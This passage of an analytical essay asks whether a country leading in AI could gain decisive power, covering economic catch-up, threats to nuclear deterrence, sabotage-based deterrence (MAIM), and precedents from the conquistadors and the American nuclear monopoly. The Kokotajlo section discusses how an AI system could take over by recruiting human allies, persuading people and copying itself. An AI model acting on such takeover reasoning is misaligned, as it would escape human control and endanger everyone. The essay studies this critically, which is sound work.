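| 1800 | 4.3 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 33.3 |
| 1860 | 19.9 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 19.7 |
| 1880 | 22.9 | 14.7 | 8.5 | 12.5 |
| 1900 | 18.5 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 6.2 |

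Britain was even more dominant in the industries that used the new technologies. *British and European industrialization* (Harley, 2013) cites an estimate that British factories made about two thirds of the world's output in these industries by the 1850s. Machine spinning had cut the price of coarse cotton yarn to about a third of its earlier level.

Yet British factory workers produced little more than their rivals. Harley reports that in 1871 output per worker in German manufacturing was 93% of the British level, while across the whole economy it was only 60%. Much of the difference came from farming, where British workers were far more productive. Britain was also already fairly rich when the Industrial Revolution began. Its wealth in 1870 was thus only partly a result of the famous inventions.

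British growth never became explosive. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, puts growth in output per person at 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870, enough to slightly more than double it in 170 years. Britain pulled ahead mainly because its economy shrank less often and less severely than others did. The British case therefore cannot show what would happen if growth kept accelerating. It is a better test of whether a technological leader can stay ahead when others are free to learn from it.

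Industrial strength helped Britain maintain the strongest navy and a very large empire. But it did not enable Britain to dictate to the United States or Germany, and both were catching up by the end of the nineteenth century.

### How other countries caught up

Britain tried to keep its industrial methods at home by barring skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricting the export of machinery until 1843, but people and designs got out anyway. Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English cotton mill, left for America in 1789 and helped build a water-powered spinning mill there within a few years.

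Economic conditions may have delayed diffusion more than the law did. Broadberry describes the economic historian Robert Allen's explanation that British inventors designed machines that saved labour and burned coal because wages were high and coal was cheap in Britain. The early machines were often unprofitable where workers cost less and fuel cost more. Later improvements made them worth using almost anywhere.

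From about 1870, other countries grew faster than Britain. Macmillan's *A History of Western Society* gives an index of industrial output per person in which Britain in 1900 equals 100. Britain rose from 87 in 1880 to 115 in 1913, the United States from 38 to 126, and Germany from 25 to 85.

The United States and Germany overtook Britain only partly by copying its factories. In 1871, about half of American and German workers were still in agriculture, compared with 22% in Britain. Broadberry finds that both countries pulled ahead largely by moving people out of farming and by improving services such as transport and distribution. American industrial workers were already more productive than British ones by 1870. Barriers to competition later slowed Britain's response to new technology. A leader can therefore fall behind even when its rivals are not copying it especially well.

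The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks people pay too much attention to who invents a technology. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, about his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he explains that a technology matters only once people use it. This is especially important for a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, which has uses in nearly every part of the economy. The country that adopts it most widely gains the most. On Ding's account, the United States rose around 1900 by spreading machine tools through many industries, even though Germany led in some of the most celebrated new ones, such as chemicals.

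Ding also calls this process diffusion, but he means the spread of a technology through a country's own economy. He does not offer it as a complete explanation of Britain's rise. In a 2025 podcast for the think tank ECIPE, he said his book addresses the narrower question of how the new technology gave Britain its productivity lead, assuming that technology drove the country's rise.

If Ding is right, the country with the best AI could still lose ground to one that used slightly worse AI in more of its economy. A lead of a few months in research would matter little. Wide adoption at home would also make secrecy harder, since thousands of companies would have the technology and any of them might leak it. Davidson's leader would have to spread AI quickly among its own firms while keeping it from firms in other countries.

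### How quickly economies could change

Even a country that wanted to adopt AI everywhere might need a long time to do it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. For example, AI might discover new drugs much faster, but testing them on patients would still take years unless the rules and methods changed too. An earlier essay by two of them, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), argues that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention.

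Such delays would give rivals time to catch up before the leader gained much from its AI. Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would make a lasting monopoly unlikely. They present these ideas as a worldview and plan research to test parts of it.

The argument is most persuasive for hospitals, courts and established companies. It applies less clearly to a leader that builds automated factories from scratch, because these have no existing workforce to reorganise. They would still need land, electricity and permits. A government willing to override regulators and local opposition could provide these faster than one that was not, so slow adoption might favour some countries over others.

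Most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth greatly, as Davidson acknowledges. One reason is that production involves many tasks, and doing more of one cannot fully make up for neglecting another. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026), written for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, models this idea. In the model, as long as people must do some tasks, each added machine brings a smaller gain. Once machines do every task, that limit disappears, and an economy can grow quickly by reinvesting its output in more machines.

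Latham-Proença assumes that a fully automated economy would grow 18% a year, a figure from an earlier theoretical study, and that rich countries now grow at 2%. On these assumptions, growth would reach 12.1% if machines took over three quarters of the work that people do now, and 7.7% if they took over half. He adds that people may also spend more of their money on things they want from other people, such as teaching or live performance, which would keep some work from being automated. All of these rates would be extraordinary by historical standards. But even 18% is steady growth, with output doubling roughly every four years, and Davidson's argument needs growth that keeps accelerating for longer. Latham-Proença accepts that automated research could cause such acceleration.

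Latham-Proença mainly studies what happens to poorer countries. In his model, a firm automates a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a worker. Low wages, expensive loans and unreliable electricity delay automation, much as cheap labour once made British machines unprofitable abroad. If the cost of machines halves every three years, a country where machines are ten times less competitive with workers will automate about ten years later. His central scenario uses a ten-year delay, based partly on a study of 25 technologies in 139 countries, which implies that the internet, personal computers and mobile phones reached slow adopters about six to eight years after fast ones.

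The delay is costly because it comes while growth is speeding up. Once both groups of countries have the full boost to growth,

income without the delay ÷ income with the delay = e^(B × D)

where B is the boost to annual growth and D is the delay in years. With a boost of 16 percentage points and a delay of ten years, the ratio is 4.95. After 25 years, a poor country would have about a fifth of the income it would have had with no delay. In the model the gap then stays the same size, because nothing in it makes the slower country catch up. In reality, the gap could close if the boost faded, or if poorer countries could copy ideas freely and grow faster than the leaders.

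The same formula gives a much smaller gap between close rivals. At 18% growth a year, a country one year behind the leader would end up with an economy about 15% smaller than if it had kept pace, and a country three months behind would lose only about 4%. For one of two equal economies to reach 90% of their combined output, it would have to double just over three more times than the other. A ten-year lead would be enough if output doubled about every three years, but a three-month lead would be enough only if output doubled about every month. An AI leader could therefore leave most poor countries far behind and still gain little on its closest rival, unless growth became far faster than 18% a year or the leader found a way to hold that rival back.

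## Whether AI could defeat nuclear-armed rivals

A country that outgrew all its rivals would still face their nuclear weapons. Nine countries have them, and several could absorb a nuclear attack and then destroy the attacker's cities. Strategists call this ability a secure second strike. Trying to conquer a country with this ability would bring unacceptable losses, even to an attacker with far more money and better technology.

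In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argue that nuclear weapons help states resist coercion by much richer rivals. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, but the United States has limited leverage over Russia on issues that Russian leaders consider vital. The United States and South Korea together have a 1,000-fold economic advantage over North Korea and still struggle to coerce it. Winter-Levy explains that disputes between nuclear powers favour the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war, and a government fighting for its survival will run very large risks.

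Nuclear weapons are much less useful for stopping a rival from getting richer than for deterring an attack, because few people would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over another country's economic growth. A country that leads in AI could therefore leave its rivals alone for years, outgrow them, and spend its new wealth on forces that could disarm them.

Lalwani lists three ways to do that. The leader could destroy a rival's whole arsenal in one attack, cut the rival's commanders off from their weapons, or shoot down the missiles that survive. Any such plan would have to work almost perfectly. Suppose a rival has a total of 100 silos, mobile launchers and submarines, and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. The attacker would then have only a 37% chance of destroying all 100. At 99.9% each, the chance would be 90%, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance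 that at least one survives and could retaliate. A single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

Strategists disagree about whether the ability to destroy most, but not all, of a rival's nuclear weapons is worth having. Most academics think an attack that destroyed 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would still be disastrous for the United States. American policy has long aimed to limit the damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. That view makes most sense for a country that expects a nuclear war anyway, whereas a government that wanted to dominate the world would have to choose to accept the loss of those two cities.

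### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. To end this protection, AI would have to combine faint signals from many kinds of sensors well enough to track every submarine at once.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed case that AI could defeat nuclear-armed rivals. Pimpale expects large satellite networks to detect submarines some of the time and underwater drones to track them afterwards. He argues that both are possible in principle but have so far cost too much, and that AI could make them affordable by doing most of the engineering.

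Somebody would still have to build and launch this equipment. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a new radar network in 2028, and Pimpale does not expect the large fall in costs until the mid-2030s. Rivals would see the satellites and many of the drones, and could respond with jamming and decoys. Russia and China also keep their submarines fairly close to home, where they can guard them. In a study cited by Winter-Levy, Tom Stefanick concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

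A temporary advantage has a precedent in the Cold War. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the American navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea, but it could never track them well enough to make a disarming attack possible.

Mobile launchers, the missile-carrying trucks that Russia and China use, may be more vulnerable to a sudden improvement in AI. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. Better software could search this material without new satellites, and rivals might not notice the change. The attacker would still need to locate every launcher within minutes or hours, deep inside hostile territory.

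Some countermeasures are very cheap and don't require advanced AI. A defender can cover roads with netting, build dummy launchers or drive the real ones faster. Iskander Rehman argues in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that AI would also make deception much more effective. It could insert false images into a satellite feed or make underwater drones imitate a submarine. He expects AI to "accelerate and distort" the contest between hiding and finding, and each side's advantages to be brief and hard to measure.

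### Missile defence

An attacker that missed some of its targets would need missile defences to stop the surviving warheads. If 20 warheads survived and the defences had a 90% chance of stopping each one, the chance of stopping them all would be only 12%. The defences would also have less than half an hour to tell real warheads from decoys, with both travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a system that could cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but could not stop all of Russia's.

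Pimpale thinks the main obstacle is the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side pays for a weapon with what the other pays to neutralise it. In his example, stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor, which favours the attacker. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's costs stayed the same, the advantage would shift to the defender.

That example requires costs to fall a hundredfold, but Pimpale predicts roughly a tenfold fall. That would only make the interceptor as cheap as the missile, and the missile's owner could still add inexpensive decoys. Even tenfold may be optimistic. In the accounts of the two rocket companies Pimpale uses, research and administration make up about half to two thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, AI would also have to cut the cost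 of making the rockets by between two thirds and four fifths. Pimpale replies that manufacturing also includes a lot of engineering, and that cheaper design would lower the price of bought-in parts. He also expects larger savings on military equipment, which involves more paperwork and security.

Missile defences take years to build, which gives rivals time to add missiles or find other ways to deliver a warhead. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that missile interceptors could not stop. Pimpale accepts that building more weapons would work for a while. But if the leader could counter each new weapon for less than the rival paid to build it, the rival would eventually lose the arms race. A treaty could limit interceptors and satellites, though the leader would have little reason to sign it.

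### Cyberattacks on command systems

A cyberattack would require no new factories, so it might become possible sooner than the other methods. Until it had destroyed a rival's weapons, the attacker would have to keep the rival's leaders from detecting the attack or ordering a response. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible of the ways AI might threaten command systems, and the hardest to assess.

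Nuclear command networks have many backups. The American one contains more than 150 systems by Lalwani's count and more than 250 by Rehman's. Even disabling the whole network might not prevent retaliation. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have told them to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a partly automated system designed to pass on launch authority if an attack kills the leadership. North Korea said in 2022 that an attack on its command system would trigger an automatic nuclear strike.

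Research on AI and cyberattacks does not settle how vulnerable these networks are. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) examined nine arguments that AI favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders, and concluded that no single answer covers the whole field. According to the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), any shift in the balance could be significant but difficult to measure. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found that the AI of April 2026 made hacking skills far more widely available than the models of 2025 had. But helping a novice attack ordinary systems is a very different task from disabling a nuclear power's best-protected networks.

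An attacker also could not test its methods on the real networks without risking discovery, and a rival might mistake the test for the start of a war. The attacker would have to rely on simulations of systems it only partly understood. Pimpale himself thinks an outright takeover of early-warning systems is unlikely, though an attack might delay or confuse the people who use them.

### Very large autonomous forces

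AI could also let a country build enormous numbers of cheap drones. A report from the research organisation RAND, which Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, helped to write, advises the American military to make more use of mass and deception. As ScienceBlog describes the report, a swarm of 950 simple drones can beat a smaller number of better ones. The usual mathematical argument is Lanchester's square law, in which

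fighting strength = quality of each unit × (number of units)²

Under Lanchester's square law, a force with three times as many drones could match an opponent whose drones were nine times as good. The law assumes that every drone can reach a target, which favours the larger side.

A country with automated factories could build far more drones than its rivals, but this would take time. Going from 10,000 drones a year to 10 million would take about ten years if output doubled every year, or about ten months if it doubled every month. Rivals could build cheap drones of their own, and they would not need to match the leader's best designs.

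Defeating a rival's conventional forces with drones would leave its nuclear weapons in place, and a government about to lose its country would have a very strong reason to use them. The drones would therefore also have to find and destroy the nuclear forces, which is difficult because those forces can be hidden. Drones could still be decisive against countries without nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed allies.

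### A sudden advantage

Most of these countermeasures work only if rivals have time to use them. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether the leader turns AI progress into military advantage faster than its rivals can adapt. He and Lalwani accept that a very fast intelligence explosion could change their conclusions. The risk is greatest from improvements that rivals cannot see, such as better analysis of intelligence already collected.

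Some delays would remain even then. Armed forces need time to test new systems and change their plans, and nobody can rehearse a disarming attack on a real opponent. Lalwani asks listeners to imagine an AI system that reports the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons to the president with 100% confidence. The president would have to trust the report enough to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons, and would also have to want such a war. American leaders did not attack the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons.

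Pimpale thinks greater accuracy could weaken this reluctance. Precise missiles could carry much smaller warheads, so a disarming attack might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. Even if the attack itself killed fewer people, leaders would still have to consider what would happen if it failed.

The fear of such an attack could be dangerous long before anyone was able to carry it out. Winter-Levy and Pimpale expect worried governments to build more weapons and take risks with the ones they have. They might launch at the first warning of an attack, or let junior commanders decide when to fire. A war could then start by accident, without bringing anyone closer to total control.

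### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Rivals that feared for their deterrent could attack the leader's AI programme before it produced any new weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) bases a strategy called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) on this possibility. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain sole dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

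Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the idea with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. A state with sole access to superintelligence could invent weapons so quickly that it might overcome nuclear deterrence.
2. Its rivals could not trust a promise to use this power peacefully.
3. The likeliest way to get so far ahead is to automate AI research completely. This could also produce an AI that nobody controls, so rivals have reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails.
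4. Rivals are able to disrupt it, because advanced AI needs huge data centres and a fragile supply of chips, and most laboratories have poor security.
5. A state that expects this response has much less reason to try.

Under MAIM, rivals act first, whereas in nuclear deterrence a country threatens to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM's approach to efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They want states to announce which activities they would treat as a threat, begin with mild sabotage, and develop ways to check what happens in each other's data centres. They also advise against protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals would see this as a serious escalation.

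### Whether rivals would see the threat

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that spies could easily misjudge a rival's AI progress. They can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may leave no visible trace. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed much less computing power than they expected. If a government missed such a breakthrough, it might act too late. It might also mistake a harmless new data centre for a bid for dominance and attack it.

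Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI improves in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack. A nuclear test is much easier to recognise. Rehman recounts that American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet test by collecting radioactive particles from the air.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated AI research would be a clear enough warning, and that most forecasts put superintelligence months or years after that point. They also argue that a threat can work without an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be.

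The point about vague threats is reasonable, but the warning may be much less clear than Hendrycks and Khoja suggest. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's employees and private data, could not say precisely how much the company's research had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would usually know less. Automation is also likely to spread gradually from one part of research to the next, so there may be no particular day when it becomes complete.

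### Whether they would act, and what would follow

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a rival would dare to carry out the threat. America's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on a data centre would be even more provocative. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war, especially if they were unsure what superintelligence could do. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments come to understand the danger. They also point out that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals and prepare ways to disrupt them.

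*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), makes a different objection. A state that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, which is about the worst that sabotage could do to it, so it might carry on and hope the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would still be useful if it only slowed the project, and that the leader would have to spend money on protection instead of research.

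Sabotage could matter a great deal when leads are short. A company three months ahead loses its whole lead if sabotage stops its work for three months while its rivals keep going. But the attack would have to come before the leader finished the systems it needed, and the leader might have copies of its models elsewhere. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. That is a strong objection to trying to destroy a country's whole AI industry, but a weaker one to interrupting a few large projects.

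The most serious objection is that MAIM could cause the war it is meant to prevent. Arnold describes how each side, expecting an attack on its AI programme, might decide to strike first. Rehman and his co-writers fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would create this danger, and that agreed warnings and limited steps would reduce it. Their reply is convincing on communication but less convincing as a defence of keeping data centres vulnerable, since an easy target makes a hasty attack more tempting.

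Mazarr would do the opposite. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and to disperse and protect their data centres in case the promise fails. RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making the AI industry more resilient and developing defences against new AI weapons, a strategy that does not depend on winning the race. Mueller and Mazarr wrote the 2025 commentary with Rehman, so these proposals are not fully independent assessments.

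Mazarr's plan depends on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, with no moment at which one country gains absolute superiority. In that case, stronger protection makes everyone safer. If automated research instead produced a sudden lead, the same protection would shield the leading country while it tried to dominate the others. Segal assumes neither outcome in *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. He thinks superintelligence would transform the strategic landscape but may not arrive, and he advises the United States to prepare for an uncertain distribution of power. He also says private laboratories understand the technology better than governments do, so even the leading country's government might be unprepared for a breakthrough.

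### What would have to change for deterrence to fail

Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* identifies three conditions for deterrence. A country's leaders must be able and willing to retaliate, enough of its weapons must survive an attack, and the retaliation must do harm that the attacker cares about. Whoever leads in AI would have to eliminate at least one of these conditions for every nuclear-armed rival, because disarming Russia would achieve little if China could still retaliate.

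The best evidence that submarines were no longer safe would be a navy tracking all of its own submarines for months while their crews used decoys and jamming. Missile defence would require interceptors that cost less than the warheads and decoys they were meant to stop, and a country would have to deploy them in very large numbers. Rivals' reactions would be harder to interpret. China, for example, might suddenly expand its arsenal because its submarines were vulnerable, or only because its leaders feared they soon would be.

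A government would also have to trust its new capabilities enough to risk its own cities. Pimpale does not count an advantage as decisive if its holder would never plausibly use it, though a threat could be enough if rivals believed it. Deterrence would do little to stop a ruler who did not care how many citizens died.

Outsiders would probably see new satellites and interceptors years before they were ready. But if AI had located every mobile launcher in existing images, or found a way into a rival's command network, there might be no public sign before an ultimatum.

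## What small conquering forces and the American nuclear monopoly show

In the early sixteenth century, a few hundred Spaniards overthrew the two largest empires in the Americas. Between 1945 and 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, yet it conquered nobody with them. People cite both episodes when arguing about whether the leader in AI could take over the world. The conquests suggest that a small group can defeat much larger societies without an overwhelming advantage. But judging by the nuclear monopoly, a country can also hold an extraordinary weapon for years and gain little control over its main rival.

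### Three conquests

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher who warns that he is not a historian, brought the conquests into the AI debate in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020). By his figures, Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in the spring of 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, over 200,000 of them in its capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés fought some peoples on the way there and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. The emperor, Montezuma, let Cortés into the city. Cortés then took him hostage and tried to govern through him.

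In 1520 the city rose against the Spaniards, who escaped with heavy losses. They recovered in Tlaxcala, a rival city that joined them against the Aztecs. In May 1521 they attacked Tenochtitlan with about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannons, 13 boats and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. The city fell that August, a little over two years after the landing.

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 men. The empire was large, but it was suffering from an epidemic and a civil war. The emperor Atahualpa, who had just defeated his brother in that war, agreed to meet the Spaniards because they claimed to come in peace. They ambushed his retinue, captured him, gave orders through him for months and then killed him. Some Inca generals helped them take the capital, Cuzco. Their puppet emperor, Manco Inca, later rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he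 could not retake Cuzco. The Spaniards also fought a civil war among themselves, and they did not control the whole region until 1572.

Portuguese ships first reached the Indian Ocean in 1498. In 1506 Afonso de Albuquerque and the king of Portugal planned to seize the ports that controlled its trade. Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers. He faced rich states that knew gunpowder well, and in several battles they had more cannons than he did. His ships, armour and guns were somewhat better, and he found local allies. He captured Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511. His attack on Aden failed in 1513, and he did not secure Hormuz until 1515, so Kokotajlo is too generous in saying that Albuquerque completed the plan by 1513.

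### Conquest without superior strength

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as a largely diplomatic process of persuading people to obey. A conqueror can begin with one weak opponent, and each victory brings in allies for the next battle. Kokotajlo was arguing against a simple model in which an AI system that starts in a laboratory with few resources must become stronger than the rest of the world combined before it can take over, and so needs almost godlike technology.

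Kokotajlo thinks the Europeans' weapons were better than their opponents' but far from unbeatable. Early guns took about two minutes to reload, so the Europeans mostly fought with swords. Many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home, even though they would have known the country much better than the Spaniards did.

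He also credits the Europeans' greater experience of this kind of war. The Portuguese had been seizing ports along the African coast for decades, and Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done. The Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with Europeans and misjudged what the invaders were willing to do. This implies that an AI system with only moderately better software, strategy and powers of persuasion might be able to take over by working through human followers.

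The thought experiment rests on intuition, and some military historians think the gap in weapons was much wider than Kokotajlo believes. The Aztecs and Incas had no steel, guns or horses, and small groups of cavalry sometimes routed thousands of men on foot. If those historians are right, Mexico and Peru are better evidence for the familiar idea that a large technological lead can make up for small numbers. Albuquerque's campaigns would then be the only one of the three cases where a modest advantage was enough.

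### Allies, disease and selection

Native warriors made up about 99% of the army that attacked Tenochtitlan, by Kokotajlo's figures. The Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors, so the two sides were roughly equal in size. Kokotajlo could reasonably reply that this supports his model, since Cortés began with 500 men and recruited the rest. But Cortés had a large army by the decisive battle. A would-be world ruler would likewise need a coalition about as strong as its remaining opponents by the final fight.

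It is harder to explain why the Spaniards ended up ruling their allies. They broke their treaties and took over the whole region, even though the allies outnumbered them by about a hundred to one. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler used the divisions among the Spaniards in the same way. He thinks superior cunning is only part of the answer and does not identify the rest. One likely reason is that ships kept bringing more Spaniards while epidemics kept killing the native population. An AI system that could copy itself could have a similar advantage over its human allies.

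Critics of Kokotajlo's article attribute the conquests mainly to smallpox and other diseases from Europe, to which people in the Americas had no immunity. Smallpox reached the Aztecs in the middle of the war and killed Montezuma's successor. Many historians think an epidemic also killed the previous Inca emperor and so started the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Kokotajlo first conceded that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but withdrew the concession after reading three long history books.

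He replies that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success, and that even if it cut an empire's strength by 90%, a conqueror outmatched by 10,000 to one would still be outmatched by 1,000 to one. His arithmetic is correct, but he assumes that a society's strength falls in proportion to its population. An empire that loses most of its people may also lose its commanders, tax collectors and ability to act together, which would leave it far weaker than its remaining population suggests.

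No epidemic helped Albuquerque, but he captured ports and did not try to conquer the empires behind them. His strong ships let him choose where to attack and leave when a fight went badly. None of the three cases therefore shows a force with a modest technological lead conquering an empire without the help of an epidemic.

The British takeover of Bengal is a closer parallel. In 1757 Robert Clive, an officer of the East India Company, defeated an army of about 50,000 with about 3,000 men, most of them Indian. He had secretly won over one of the enemy's commanders, Mir Jafar, whose troops stayed out of the fighting. Eight years later the company, a private business, was collecting Bengal's taxes. Clive's deal with Mir Jafar supports Kokotajlo's point about alliances.

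Kokotajlo may also have picked unusual successes. He acknowledges that perhaps six to twelve other expeditions wandered the Americas, found little and starved, and that Cortés and Pizarro nearly met the same fate. But he points out that the Americas had no other empires as large as the two that fell. He also thinks three such conquerors from one small part of Europe, within about thirty years, are too many to explain by luck.

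That is a good reason to reject pure luck, but it does not give a success rate. Kokotajlo found Albuquerque by looking for a third success, and such a search would not turn up failures, some of which were serious. In 1578, for example, the king of Portugal invaded Morocco and lost his army and his life.

Even the successful conquests took a long time to produce firm control. At first the Spaniards did not speak the local languages, so they governed through native elites and kept the existing systems of tribute and forced labour. Spain and Portugal still had powerful rivals in Europe and Asia. The conquests are evidence that a small group can seize a large region quickly, which is much less than total control.

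### How much power the bomb gave

The American monopoly lasted from the first nuclear test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet one on 29 August 1949, a little over four years. For most of that time the United States had very few bombs. The Department of Energy (1993) published these totals:

| Year | American atomic bombs |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |
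| 1950 | 299 |

In early 1947 the United States probably had enough parts for about seven bombs but had not assembled any. Assembling one took a team of 39 men about two days. Until the end of 1948, only about thirty bombers could carry an atomic bomb, and they needed bases in places such as Britain or Okinawa to reach Soviet cities.

American war plans of the period eventually called for up to 292 atomic bombs, more than the country had until 1950. The planners also expected the Soviet army to overrun most of Western Europe within weeks, regardless of the bombing. Although the weapon was revolutionary, the United States didn't have a large arsenal until about the time its monopoly ended.

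### Preventive war

Some prominent people wanted to use the American nuclear monopoly before it ended. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists the generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay among those who favoured force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. The military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that American bombers would destroy the Soviet Union's atomic facilities unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, argued for threatening war because he expected that two nuclear-armed superpowers would eventually fight, and that an earlier war would kill fewer people.

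The United States had several reasons not to attack the Soviet Union. The American public was tired of war and wanted its soldiers home, and some officials thought an unprovoked attack would violate American principles. The military did not know where most of the Soviet atomic facilities were. A limited strike would probably have started a general war, in which the Soviet Union could have occupied much of Europe for at least a year. Zaidi and Dafoe roughly estimate that such a war would have killed millions of Soviet citizens and at least hundreds of thousands of people in allied countries.

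American leaders also believed they had plenty of time. Many officials were so sure of their country's lead that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests. Public support for a preventive war grew noticeably only after 1950, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb. A leader in AI might make the same mistake and wait until its rivals had caught up, or strike too early because it wrongly thought they were close.

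It is hard to say how much of this restraint came from moral concerns and how much from military weakness. A dictator in Truman's place might have cared less about casualties and public opinion, but he would have had the same 13 bombs in 1947. The monopoly is therefore weak evidence about what a ruthless government would do with an advantage it could use quickly and at little risk.

### The offer to give up the monopoly

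In 1946 the United States proposed to hand its nuclear monopoly to an international body. The proposal came from a report by a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, whose technical advisers included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the design of the first bombs. Under their scheme, an Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could help make a bomb. It would spread the plants over many countries, so that no country could take them all if the scheme collapsed. The United States would give up its own bombs in stages.

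The financier Bernard Baruch, whom Truman appointed to present the proposal to the United Nations, made it tougher. The Baruch Plan would have taken away the great powers' veto in atomic matters and threatened violators with swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack. It also began with a survey of Soviet uranium. The American commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, objected that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium supplies, and would have to give up both before the United States gave up anything comparable.

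The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a plan that reversed the order. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy any they had within three months. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. The United States would have disarmed while relying largely on Soviet promises. When the United Nations commission voted on the Baruch Plan in December 1946, ten countries supported it, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and their abstentions in practice killed the plan.

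Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better drafting would have saved the plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb. Many American officials expected their country to stay ahead for years and saw little reason to give up the weapon. Stalin had already committed to building his own bomb. Carl Robichaud, in the magazine Asterisk, quotes Gromyko as saying later that Stalin would never have abandoned the bomb and knew that Truman would not either.

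An agreement on AI would face the same inspection problem, probably in a worse form, because AI progress is harder to see from outside than a bomb plant. Still, it is remarkable that the American government made the offer at all. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that frightening new technology can turn radical ideas into official policy, though support for them may not last.

### Soviet conduct under the monopoly

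The bomb gave the United States little diplomatic leverage. Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped it would help him negotiate with the Soviet Union, but by the end of 1945 he had seen that it was not helping. Over the next few years the Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The monopoly's clearest effect on Soviet policy was to speed up work on a Soviet bomb, into which Stalin put enormous resources.

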